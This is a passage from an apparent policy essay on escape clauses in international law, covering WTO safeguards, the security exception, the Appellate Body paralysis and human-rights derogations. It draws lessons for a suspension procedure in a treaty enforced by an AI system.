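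Other governments have also failed the unforeseen-developments test. Zhou and Fang reviewed every WTO safeguard dispute from 1995 to 2022 and found that governments had lost on this point in almost every ruling that addressed it. Governments had largely ignored the test for decades after the hats case, and the 1995 agreement does not mention it. Only Mexico seems to have proposed including it during the negotiations, and nobody took up the idea.

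The first two WTO panels to consider the unforeseen developments test, in cases about Korean dairy imports and Argentine footwear imports, held that it no longer applied. The Appellate Body overruled them, reasoning that a safeguard must satisfy Article XIX as well as the newer Agreement on Safeguards. An authority must therefore identify the unforeseen development and show how it led to the increase in imports. The explanation must appear in the authority's own report, and government lawyers cannot supply it once the dispute has begun.

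Many authorities made little attempt to meet this standard. In disputes about lamb and pipes, the American commission had not addressed the question because American law did not require it to. Indonesia named the 2008 financial crisis and a shift from wood to light steel in construction, but did not explain why either was unforeseen. India made a more serious effort in a steel case, describing excess capacity around the world and Russia's difficulties in its usual markets. But most of the extra steel had come from Japan and South Korea, and India did not connect those imports to those events.

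The legal scholar Alan Sykes called this body of case law a "mess". According to Zhou and Fang, he and other critics objected that the 1995 agreement had dropped the test and that panels had no clear way to apply it. Part of the problem is that nearly any event can pass as unforeseen in an old agreement, because it is hard to show that a negotiator in 1947 should have foreseen something that happened many decades later. The American government complained that the rulings made safeguards almost impossible to use.

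Zhou and Fang disagree. They argue that most governments lost because they had skipped the question or answered it in a few lines, and that better data could have filled even the gaps in the two steel cases. A government that loses can also investigate again, and may be able to keep the measure in place meanwhile. Their reading of the cases seems right, but it also suggests that the test depends more on the quality of a report than on whether an emergency exists.

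A government passed the test for the first time in 2021, when a panel upheld American safeguards on solar panels. The United States argued that it had not foreseen China's industrial policies or the excess capacity they would create. Zhou and Fang object that China had been publishing plans to support its energy industries since 1986, and that the panel accepted the American claim with hardly any supporting explanation. China appealed, although the Appellate Body could no longer hear cases. Two later panels went back to the stricter approach.

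If the "unforeseen developments" test were applied to an AI enforcer, it would exclude faults that people had warned about, as Article 62 of the Vienna Convention would. Those are the faults a suspension clause would most need to cover.

### The surge of 2026

Governments opened 424 safeguard investigations between 1995 and 2023 (WTO, *Safeguard Initiations by Reporting Member*) and imposed 213 measures (WTO, *Safeguard Measures by Reporting Member*). That is about seven measures a year, more than twice the rate under GATT, although the WTO also has more members. India, Indonesia and Türkiye together imposed a third of the measures, while Australia, the most frequent user before 1995, imposed none.

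New investigations reached a record 34 in 2002 and had fallen to 4 by 2022. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 21 by the middle of June 2026. These recent investigations include cases from Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which seldom use safeguards, and cover products ranging from structural steel to breakfast cereal. Rising Chinese exports are surely part of the explanation, but the products show no obvious pattern.

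At least six more investigations followed between September and November, bringing the total for 2026 to at least 27. The EU opened three, into hybrid vehicles, PET resin and composite materials, according to WTO notices and the European Commission. Zimbabwe opened one into pasta, the Philippines one into pork and South Africa one into float glass, according to WTO notices from October and November. In late October, the WTO's safeguards committee had a record 48 items about safeguard actions on its agenda (WTO 2026).

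Safeguards are still a small part of trade protection. Governments opened 14 safeguard investigations in all of 2025. By comparison, WTO monitoring to mid-October 2025 found that members were opening about 32 trade-remedy investigations a month, including antidumping cases.

At the same meeting, the committee discussed a new way around the rules. The EU's 2018 steel safeguard had reached the eight-year limit by mid-2026 and expired. In July, the EU changed its underlying tariff commitments on certain steel products instead. Japan objected that the change seemed intended to keep equivalent restrictions in place. The United Kingdom did something similar when its own steel safeguard ended. Both replied that their new measures were not safeguards. The return rule ended the safeguards on time, but conditions for steel exporters may not have changed much.

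### Abused, or too demanding?

Governments do not seem to have abused Article XIX often. They rarely used it under GATT, and since 1995 they have imposed only about one measure for every two investigations. Before 1995 the worst problem was protection that lasted for years, as with Australian cars, and the new time limits addressed that directly. The long run of cases governments have lost is weaker evidence of abuse than it looks, because most of the rulings concerned missing explanations, and an industry can be in real trouble even if the official report on it is poor.

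The evidence that governments avoided using the clause is much stronger. Strict rulings on unforeseen developments cannot have started this avoidance, because antidumping duties already far outnumbered safeguards before the WTO existed. The more likely causes are those Bown describes and the duty to treat all exporters alike. Governments used safeguards more after the 1995 agreement made them easier to use, but they still used antidumping far more because it was easier still.

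Bown concludes that little more can be gained by reducing what governments must give up to use a safeguard, which in many cases is already nothing for three years. He would instead make the alternatives more expensive by having governments pay disputed antidumping duties into an escrow account, with the money going back to the exporters if the WTO found the duties unlawful. Messerlin (2005), in *Need for Coherence Among the WTO's Escape Clauses*, finds little consistency left among the conditions for the WTO's exceptions, and says that domestic lobbies constantly press governments to stretch them.

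If formally pausing an AI enforcer required too much evidence or was too burdensome, a government could let its sensors fall into disrepair, or two governments could quietly agree to withhold the same data. Like voluntary export restraints, such a deal might never come before the other parties, because both states that knew about it would want it to continue. The treaty would have to make these methods less attractive than openly asking for a pause.

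## Trade law's security exception and the blocking of its appeals court

Governments have also escaped trade rules without meeting the conditions for a safeguard. They can claim that national security requires it, which GATT permits under Article XXI. That article sets no time limit and does not mention compensation. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals court has also had too few judges to hear cases. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the empty court and keep the ruling from taking effect.

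### How far the security exception is self-judging

Article XXI(b) lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but the action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or occur in time of war or some "other emergency in international relations".

The dispute is over how much the words "it considers" cover. On the narrowest reading, the state decides only whether its action is necessary. On a broader reading, it also decides which of its security interests are essential. On the broadest, it decides whether an emergency exists as well, which would make the exception fully self-judging.

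When American negotiators drafted the security exception in 1947, they argued over whether each country should interpret it for itself, according to the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first panel report to interpret the exception. Some wanted this so that the United States would keep its freedom of action. Others expected foreign governments to abuse such a clause, and one said it would be better to abandon the whole trade charter than to let countries escape it on the pretext of national security. The second group won the delegation's vote. When a Dutch delegate asked what counted as an emergency, the Americans cited the two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already strictly controlled its trade.

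The panel surveyed past uses of the exception and found that for decades governments mostly kept it for armed conflicts and acute crises. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by Kho, McNamara and colleagues, reviews some more unusual uses, including Sweden's 1975 import quotas on footwear.

The case decided in 2019 began in September 2016, when Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia made the traffic detour through Belarus and barred some goods unless it gave special permission. It argued that it had acted in an emergency that began in 2014, and that the panel had no power to review the matter. Russia would not describe the emergency openly. Instead, it asked the panel to imagine a country whose neighbour had lost control of their shared border, then pointed to a document in which Ukraine had mentioned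 the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

The panel held that it could review Russia's claim. It reasoned that the three situations are meant to limit a state's discretion, which they could not do if the state itself decided whether they had arisen. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they affect defence, military or public-order interests.

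Russia won anyway. The panel readily found an emergency, because the United Nations General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions. It applied much looser tests to everything else. A state may define its own essential interests if it does so in good faith, but the less the emergency resembles war, the more fully it must explain them. Its measures need only be related enough to the emergency to make a security purpose plausible, and the state alone judges whether they are necessary.

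The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. Unlike the customary plea of necessity and Pelc's test, the 2019 ruling let Russia rely on a conflict in which it had annexed part of the complaining country. A clause for pausing an AI enforcer that was worded like the security exception would protect even a state that had sabotaged the system.

### The American steel and aluminium tariffs

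In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium under Section 232 of its Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. The government argued that imports and worldwide overcapacity were closing American mills, and that the country might be unable to produce enough metal for its armed forces and critical infrastructure (Raja, 2022, *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*). China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought separate complaints, and in December 2022 the same three panellists ruled against the United States in all four.

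The United States argued that the glut of steel was itself an emergency in international relations. Johnson explains in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings* that the panellists accepted that a state has broad discretion over what is necessary but held that one of the three listed situations must actually exist. In the China case, the United States submitted statements from meetings of the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly wealthy countries, that called for cooperation on excess capacity. The panel concluded that the evidence did not establish an emergency (WTO, 2022).

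| Question | Who decides | Russia, 2019 | United States, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Yes, the conflict with Ukraine | No, excess capacity did not qualify |
| Which security interests are essential? | The state, in good faith | Russia's hints about border security were just enough | The panels did not need to decide |
| Could the measures plausibly protect them? | The panel, by a low standard | Yes | The panels did not need to decide |
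| Are the measures necessary? | The state | Russia's decision stood | The panels did not need to decide |

The complaining countries had also argued that the tariffs were really safeguards and broke the safeguard rules. The panels disagreed, because the safeguards agreement does not apply to measures taken under another part of GATT, and the United States had acted under Article XXI. A government can therefore avoid the deadlines and investigations required for a safeguard by invoking security, even if its security claim later fails. The American tariffs broke other rules, including the country's tariff commitments, but by the time of the rulings they had been in place for four years and nine months, longer than the initial limit for a safeguard.

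IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) asks what would have happened if the United States had cited a different emergency, such as China or the war in Ukraine, and said that it needed steel for that situation. The writer doubts that the result would have changed. Under the 2019 panel's reasoning, the war would probably have counted as an emergency, but the government would still have had to explain how tariffs on Norwegian and Swiss metal helped to protect the United States.

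### The American position

The United States rejected the rulings on the day the WTO released them. Its trade office said the country had held for over 70 years that the WTO cannot review questions of national security (USTR, 2022). The United States would not cede such decisions to panels and did not intend to remove the tariffs. In the Russian case, it had also made the legal argument that a tribunal has no criteria for judging what a state considers essential to its own security. This argument has some force, because another paragraph of Article XXI lets a government withhold the information a panel would need.

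Kho and colleagues reply that both the text and the drafting history leave room for at least limited review. They warn that if other countries adopted the American view, any of them could justify any trade restriction by calling it a security measure. The American position is awkward because the US delegation itself voted down the broader reading in 1947.

The same negotiations do offer a possible compromise. An American delegate told Australia that a country harmed by a security measure could still seek redress, even though the measure would not violate the charter. Hrynkiv's *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law* proposes something similar for newer kinds of security measure, with compensation or retaliation to restore the balance. Using the exception currently carries no such consequence. Under this compromise, a government would still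 decide for itself what its security required, but it would have less reason to use the exception for ordinary protectionism.

Since then the United States has tried to change the rule. It included the security exception in its demands in a December 2025 paper, *On WTO Reform*. In testimony to Congress, Shaw (2026) said the administration was reasserting that the exception was always meant to be self-judging. In March 2026 the United States asked members to adopt an authoritative interpretation in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). Under the proposed text, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel would only note that a member had invoked the exception.

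Trade ministers met in Cameroon later that month, but their talks achieved relatively little, according to Policy Interns (2026). Governments have meanwhile been using the security exception more, which the WTO's annual report counts among the organisation's problems, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

### How the appeals court stopped working

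The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear an appeal. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017. As the judges' terms ran out, their number fell below three in December 2019, and the last judge left in 2020.

The United States accused the court of judicial overreach and procedural violations, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. It argued that some rulings, such as those against American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees, went beyond what governments had negotiated. It also objected that appeals ran past the 90-day limit and that judges kept deciding cases after their terms had expired. The 1995 agreement does not mention the "unforeseen developments" test for safeguards, but the judges revived it,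 which shows why some governments thought they were adding to the rules.

Kho and colleagues report that the United States later said it would not support restoring the system unless members first agreed that the security exception was entirely self-judging, a condition unrelated to the judges' conduct. In February 2026, the United States blocked a proposal from 130 members to start filling the seats, for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By June, it had done so 98 times (Moroses, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*).

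None of this suspended any trade obligations. Governments must still keep their tariffs within the agreed limits, and panels still hear complaints. But a panel's ruling becomes binding only when the members adopt it. Under the old GATT rules, a losing government could block adoption by withholding its consent. Under WTO rules, members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. Adoption must still wait until any appeal is over.

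An appeal can't finish while the WTO's appeals court has no judges. A losing government can therefore appeal "into the void", and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. The WTO's founders took away the loser's veto over rulings but let any member block the appointment of judges, and blocking appointments has largely restored the loser's veto.

The United States appealed the 2022 steel and aluminium rulings in this way. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* notes that the appeals put the disputes on hold indefinitely, so the country did not have to change its tariffs. In 2003, when the appeals court still worked, the United States had lifted its steel safeguard tariffs within weeks of losing its appeal.

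Other governments had already been doing the same. By April 2025, members had appealed 32 panel rulings to an Appellate Body that could not hear them, according to a WTO count cited in the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*. The United States was the defendant in 11 of these cases, the complainant in two, and neither in the other 19.

### Filings and compliance since 2019

WTO members started 10 disputes in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex. These numbers are low by historical standards. In *Litigating Rivalry*, Comerma (2026) counts 327 complaints against the United States, the EU, China and Russia alone between 1995 and September 2025, or about 11 a year. The loss of the appeals court can't explain the whole decline, because complaints against the United States and the EU were most frequent in the WTO's early years.

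Kho and colleagues blame the paralysis for much of it, arguing that governments began to act unilaterally on trade. Comerma puts more weight on the fact that governments still file and settle cases, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A panel can still establish publicly that a country broke the rules, which is most of what the institution has to do in Rosendorff and Milner's model. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) also catalogues cases from 2020 to 2022 in which losing governments took their appeals to arbitration or did not appeal at all.

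The effect on compliance is harder to measure, because nobody can count the restrictions governments would have avoided if they had expected a binding ruling. Kho and colleagues believe that members now ignore their obligations more freely. The steel tariffs support this view, although the United States might have defied a binding ruling on national security too. The countries that won their cases could have retaliated without WTO permission, based on the panel reports alone. IELP Blog doubted that Norway, Switzerland or Türkiye would do so, and suggested that China might not want to raise tensions further. Larger economies have less to fear from acting alone, so losing the court probably hurt small countries most.

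### A substitute court for those who want one

In 2020 the EU and several other members set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses a WTO dispute rule that lets two governments settle a case by arbitration. Participants promise in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result as final. The award does not require adoption by the other WTO members, so they cannot block it. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* explains that the first case was a dispute between the EU and Colombia over antidumping duties on frozen fries.

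The MPIA binds only the governments that join. China and the EU both support it, so it can handle appeals in disputes between them. The United States, the defendant in 165 of Comerma's 327 cases, has stayed out, so the MPIA could not help the countries that won the steel and aluminium cases. At a WTO meeting in June 2026, the EU was still complaining that members had had no guaranteed access to binding, two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, 2026). Comerma, drawing on earlier legal work, concludes that the MPIA is not a full substitute for the appeals court.

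The MPIA therefore works as fallback enforcement mainly for governments that were already willing to be judged. If the members of an AI-enforced agreement could choose whether to accept the backup after a pause began, a state that was cheating would presumably decline, so members would have to commit to the backup when they signed the agreement.

IISD observes that panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as implicitly authoritative, even in its absence. That keeps the law predictable, but if the court did overreach, panels are still applying its errors. A backup for an AI enforcer could likewise repeat the original's errors if the two shared training data or sensors.

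### A check on the court, or one member's veto

Defenders of the blockade can argue that the United States had no lesser remedy. WTO members may overrule the judges' reading of a text by adopting an authoritative interpretation, but this takes a three-quarters majority, or 125 of 166 members, which a government in the minority has little hope of getting. Leaving the WTO would have meant giving up the whole agreement. Blocking appointments was the one effective step the United States could take alone, and the Biden administration continued it after Trump's first term.

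However, the United States went far beyond its complaint about particular rulings and practices. It stopped all appeals from being heard, including those between countries that had no complaint about the judges. About 78 percent of members have asked to restart appointments. The United States is also the most frequent defendant, so it had more to gain than any other member from weaker enforcement. Kanth reported that in one week in February 2026, it blocked appointments for the 95th time and appealed a ruling on its own clean-energy tax credits to the same court, which had no judges because of its block.

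The lack of a lesser remedy explains why the blockade began better than why it has lasted. New procedures could have addressed the complaints about deadlines and judges serving past their terms. But accepting the demand for a self-judging security exception would mean giving up an obligation, and members have reason to refuse even if they agree that the judges went too far.

### What a suspension procedure might have changed

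The WTO had no procedure for suspending its appeals court, so the United States never had to prove its complaints. If the rules had let a member request a suspension on stated grounds and had given outside reviewers six months to report, the reviewers could easily have checked the procedural complaints. The complaint of overreach would have been more contentious, but the reviewers could have limited the suspension to the disputed kinds of ruling and let other appeals go ahead.

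The rules could also have let panel rulings take effect without an appeal while the court was suspended. Losing governments could not then have blocked a ruling by appealing to a court that was not operating, but panels' mistakes would have gone uncorrected. A member's response to this rule would have revealed something about its motives, since one that distrusted the appeals judges might have accepted it for a year or so, while one that mainly wanted to escape enforcement would have objected at once.

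An expiry date on the suspension would also have changed the bargaining. The court's supporters now need unanimous consent to revive it. If the seats had filled automatically after a year unless members voted to extend the suspension, the United States would have needed allies to keep the court closed.

A formal right to suspend the court would have let powerful members threaten suspension whenever they expected to lose a case. The United States would also have had little reason to follow a demanding suspension procedure while it could still achieve more by blocking appointments. The procedure could have worked only if the rules had also removed that veto, for instance by keeping judges in office until members agreed on their successors.

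An AI enforcer would depend on routine decisions too, such as paying for its computers, renewing its access to sensors and approving security updates. If any of these needed every state's consent, a single state could switch the enforcer off without using the suspension clause.

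## Emergency derogations from human-rights treaties

A government that uses an escape clause in a human-rights treaty must meet a list of conditions and announce what it is doing. These clauses involve no compensation or retaliation, because a government that jails its critics without trial mostly hurts its own people, and other countries can hardly retaliate by jailing their own critics. Breaking a trade rule, by contrast, hurts foreign exporters, whose governments can retaliate.

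The two best-known derogation clauses are Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds 173 states, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46. The American Convention on Human Rights has a similar one.

Britain proposed the Covenant's derogation clause in 1947, arguing that war already loosened a state's treaty obligations, so a clause setting out what governments could suspend would restrain them more than having no clause. *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock, 2026) describes the rest of the negotiation. The United States and the Netherlands preferred general limits on rights. France wanted the clause to cover peacetime crises as well, while other delegations doubted that anyone could define a public emergency. In 1952 the delegations agreed to limit the clause to emergencies that threaten "the life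 of the nation". They also required governments to give reasons for derogating, because governments had often abused emergency powers.

### What the clauses require

| Condition | Article 4 of the Covenant | Article 15 of the European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War, or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation |
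| Proclamation | The government must officially proclaim the emergency | Not mentioned |
| Extent | Only what the situation strictly requires, with no discrimination solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion | Only what the situation strictly requires |
| Rights that stay in force | Life, freedom from torture and slavery, no prison for debt, no retroactive criminal law, recognition as a person before the law, freedom of thought and religion | Life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war), freedom from torture and slavery, no retroactive criminal law |
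| Notice | Immediate, to the other parties through the United Nations, naming the suspended provisions and the reasons | The government must keep the Council of Europe fully informed of its measures and reasons |
| Ending | A second notice on the date the derogation ends | A notice once the measures have ended |

Suppose riots break out in one province and ordinary policing cannot contain them. The government could declare an emergency and ban marches there for three months. It could not ban marches in the rest of the country or close opposition newspapers unless the situation strictly required that too, and it could not torture rioters under any circumstances.

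In 2001 the Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the Covenant, stated that governments may not suspend rights outside the protected list at will, even when the life of the nation is in danger.

The rule for ending a derogation is the weakest part. Neither clause requires a government to name an end date in advance, although the American Convention does. The government decides when the emergency is over and may report its end long afterwards. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*, which reproduces the notices under the European Convention, shows that Moldova's emergency ended on 30 December 2023. Moldova told the Council of Europe that it had ended on 11 April 2024, more than three months later.

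### What judges check

The European Court of Human Rights can review a derogation when an affected person or another member state brings a case, and its judgments are binding. The Human Rights Committee reviews derogations from the Covenant when it examines governments' reports and individuals' complaints, but its findings are not binding. Both bodies act after a government has derogated, so each government at first judges for itself whether it may do so.

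The European Court first ruled on a derogation in *Lawless v Ireland* in 1961, and it found in Ireland's favour. Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, for five months in 1957 without trial. The Court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It accepted that Ireland faced one, since a secret army was operating from its territory and attacks were increasing. The Court also noted that Ireland's parliament and a special commission supervised the detentions.

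The *Greek case* had the opposite outcome. Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967 and claimed to be preventing a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did. In 1969 the Commission held that an emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community, and be too serious for ordinary measures. It found that Greece had faced no such emergency, and that the new government had taken more than four months to give its reasons for derogating. Greece left the Council of Europe and rejoined only after the regime fell in 1974.

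Since then, European judges have nearly always accepted a government's word that an emergency exists. In *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978), the Court reasoned that national authorities are in direct contact with the crisis and so are usually better placed than an international judge to decide whether there is an emergency and how to respond. Lawyers call the latitude this gives governments the margin of appreciation.

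The Court examines the measures themselves more closely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated so that it could indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions. The government was leaving British suspects at liberty, so it could hardly show that the emergency strictly required detaining foreign ones. Parliament replaced the scheme the following March. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court agreed with the House of Lords on both points.

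Turkey derogated after an attempted coup in July 2016. That September, police arrested Mehmet Hasan Altan, an economics professor and journalist. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in January 2018 that his detention was unlawful, but the trial courts refused to release him. Two months later, in *Mehmet Hasan Altan v Turkey*, the European Court accepted that the attempted coup had created an emergency but held that it did not justify keeping him in prison. The Court also accepted Turkey's derogation notice, even though it did not name the suspended rights. An appeals court released Altan in June.

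The European approach is roughly the reverse of the WTO panel's in the Russian transit case, where the panel judged whether there was an emergency and Russia judged what was necessary. The European approach might work better for an AI enforcer when experts disagree about whether the system is misaligned. Reviewers could leave that question open and still find that a state had paused more of the system than it needed to.

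### Which governments derogate

In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss counted 586 derogations by 33 states in the notices filed under the three treaties. Peru filed 264 of them, largely because its constitution limits a state of emergency to 60 days, after which the government must declare it again. A fairer measure is the number of years in which each country had a derogation in force. The total across all countries was 232, and the United Kingdom had the most with 28, followed by Peru with 21.

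To explain why some governments derogate, the study also had to count those that could have but did not. Its coders read the US State Department's annual human-rights reports for 1976 to 2007 and recorded every emergency, including undeclared ones. They found 1,193 cases, each covering one country in one year, in which a party to at least one of the treaties faced an emergency. Governments derogated in only about a fifth of these cases.

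Stable democracies whose courts could overrule the executive were the most likely to derogate. Their odds were almost four times those of countries with neither feature, allowing for differences in political violence, population and income. Among countries without such courts, stable democracies were no more likely to derogate than the rest.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that a derogation helps a government delay domestic challenges to its emergency measures. Voters and judges tend to tolerate such measures at first, especially if the government assures them that the measures are lawful and temporary. A notice suspending freedom of assembly in one region for a year puts that assurance on record. Opponents can also use the notice in court or at the next election if the restrictions spread beyond the region or outlast the year. Whether a country derogated did not depend on its aid from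 or trade with the United States and Europe, which suggests that governments were not filing notices to please foreign powers.

Where courts were weak and voters could not easily remove their leaders, governments had less reason to use the clause. Most restricted rights without filing a notice, since it might only draw attention to repression they would rather hide.

Countries that had derogated recently were more likely to derogate again, and autocracies and countries with weak courts kept derogations in force for long periods whether or not there was much violence. Their notices were also less informative, although on average 89 percent of all notices named the suspended rights and 86 percent gave a duration. Where courts could overrule the executive, the share giving a duration was about 30 percentage points higher than elsewhere. The study recorded only whether a court had this power,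 so some of the "strong" courts may never have used it.

Five stable democracies with strong courts (Colombia, Israel, Turkey, the United Kingdom and Venezuela) also derogated for long unbroken periods, which the theory did not predict. Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that these countries faced severe violence, and that the measures often fell on foreigners or on people in remote border regions. British voters, for example, had little reason to fear detention powers that applied only to foreigners. This explanation is plausible, but it means voters restrain a government mainly when their own rights are at stake.

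### Whether derogating governments behave better

A government that gives proper notice of a derogation may still torture people. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, used data from 1981 to 2008 to test whether violations rose while a government's derogation from the Covenant was in force. In autocracies, violations rose both for rights that can be suspended and for those that cannot. Regimes between democracy and autocracy violated some rights of each kind more often. Democracies showed no statistically significant change.

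Governments derogate during crises, when repression tends to rise anyway, so these results don't show that the notices made anything worse. But autocracies failed to protect the non-derogable rights, which are meant to be protected even in a crisis.

The COVID-19 pandemic made it easier to compare how governments use derogations, because nearly all of them faced the same emergency at once. More than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 had derogated from the Covenant by the middle of 2021. Governments derogated more readily from the regional treaties. Helfer (2021) reports in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* that by early May 2020, half the parties to the American Convention had derogated from it, compared with 21 percent for the European Convention and 8 percent for the Covenant.

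Some of the governments that stayed silent were following the rules. The treaties allow ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly to protect public health, and a government that kept within those limits did not need to derogate. The International Law Association's *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2025) therefore distinguishes among emergencies that governments declare and notify, those they declare but do not notify, and those they never declare.

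Comstock examined the timing of derogations day by day in 190 countries. A country's own COVID-19 cases, deaths and protests did not predict when it derogated. Derogations were more likely when global deaths were rising, and about 30 percent more likely when the World Health Organization (WHO) had issued a statement. Guatemala, the first to derogate, cited the WHO's declaration of an international emergency in its notice. The WHO may have issued the most statements in the months when governments were imposing lockdowns anyway. Still, governments plausibly found it easier to declare an emergency after a respected outside body had done so, and they might also find it easier to declare an AI enforcer faulty after such a body had.

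*Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) compared how governments behaved in 139 countries. Those that derogated imposed stricter measures. A typical derogating country also had an 86 to 89 percent probability of having no problem with its time limits, compared with about 66 percent for a country that had not derogated. Derogating governments were slightly less likely to discriminate, although that gap had closed by June 2021.

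According to the study's abstract, derogating governments also avoided violating non-derogable rights, but the detailed results show no measurable difference between the two groups. Enforcement on the street seems to have been somewhat more abusive in the derogating countries. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that the officials who write to the United Nations have little control over the police and soldiers who enforce a curfew. They also caution that their results do not establish causation. For example, a government that already planned to lift its restrictions in six weeks would have lost little by saying so.

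In *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Comstock, Heiss and Chaudhry found that countries where democracy was at high risk had almost four times the odds of derogating. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that stable democracies derogate most.

High-risk countries that derogated were almost certain to avoid discriminatory measures, while those that did not derogate had only about an even chance of avoiding them. But the derogating governments were slightly more likely to impose major restrictions on the media. All the high-risk countries that derogated were in Central or South America, so regional differences could explain much of the difference between the two groups. The measure of risk also includes abuses committed during the pandemic, so it partly overlaps with the conduct it is meant to explain.

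India was at high risk and did not derogate. Its constitution allows a state of emergency only for war, external aggression or armed rebellion, so the government could not declare one over a disease. It announced its national lockdown with four hours' notice, which left many migrant workers stranded far from home.

### Ukraine's derogation and other long emergencies

Governments have kept using the clauses since the pandemic. Türkiye sent derogation notices after the earthquakes of February 2023. In March 2026 Moldova declared a 60-day emergency over damage to its energy infrastructure and derogated from "certain provisions" of the European Convention, without naming them.

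Ukraine first derogated in 2015, during the fighting in its east, and suspended more rights after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Its martial law lasts 90 days at a time, and parliament must approve each extension. In late October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky requested an extension until 29 January 2027 (IANS, *Ukrainian President Zelensky asks parliament to extend martial law*, 2026). Parliament approved it with 293 votes (UNN, *Парламент поддержал продление военного положения в Украине*, 2026).

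The renewal notices are short. The one Ukraine sent to the United Nations in May 2026 reports a 90-day extension from 4 May and cites Russia's aggression, but does not list the rights affected. The United Nations circular that passed this notice on to the other parties, *Ukraine* (2026), is dated 4 August, two days after the extension had run out. A government that relied on the circular would have learned of the extension too late to question it.

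Ukraine has also restored some rights during the war. Ukrinform's *MFA clarifies what it means to derogate from obligations* reports that Ukraine shortened its list of restrictions in April 2024, in its twentieth update since 2015. The Council of Europe's *Notification of Partial Withdrawal of Derogation* (2024) records the change. By January 2025, Ukraine's derogation from the European Convention covered four articles, on liberty, fair trial, private life and the right to an effective remedy.

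Nobody seriously doubts that Ukraine faces an emergency. But legal scholars, including Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, have long worried about "permanent emergencies", in which a government keeps renewing its special powers until they become part of ordinary law. Israel has had a derogation from the Covenant since 1991. The United Kingdom had derogations in force over Northern Ireland for about 21 of the 25 years before 2001. In 2001, the European Court accepted a detention there without judicial review under a ten-year-old derogation. The court noted in *A and Others* that it had never expressly required an emergency to be temporary, although the Human Rights Committee does.

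Hafner-Burton and colleagues think these worries are overstated, at least for democracies with strong courts. These democracies' long derogations mostly coincided with serious violence, and several governments narrowed them over time. In 1990, for instance, Turkey suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces, where it was fighting Kurdish militants. It lifted the restrictions in some provinces the next year, and in 1992 it restored every suspended right except one.

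A derogation's length alone is weak evidence of abuse, because a war can last for years. A better test is whether the government restores rights as the danger recedes, but Turkey's case shows the limits of that test. The right that Turkey kept suspended until 2002 was personal liberty. In *Aksoy v Turkey* (1996), the European Court found that Turkish security forces had tortured a man in 1992 and held him for at least two weeks without bringing him before a judge. Turkey had never suspended the ban on torture. But the derogation had made it easier to keep him from a judge, who might have stopped the torture by seeing him early.

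### Helfer's proposed reforms

Helfer criticises the present system because many more states took emergency measures during the pandemic than derogated. He proposes reforms in five areas:

- Embeddedness would connect the treaties to domestic emergency law. A 2018 law in the Dominican Republic is a rare example that requires the government to derogate.
- Engagement would have international bodies take up an emergency with the government while it continues. In March 2020 the Council of Europe's Secretary General wrote to Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, about his country's emergency measures, although Hungary had not derogated.
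- Information would mean fuller notices, since many are too vague for anyone to check.
- Timing concerns when derogations end and how soon someone reviews them. Sunset clauses, which end a measure automatically unless lawmakers renew it, are one model.
- Scope concerns the line between derogations and the ordinary restrictions that the treaties already allow.

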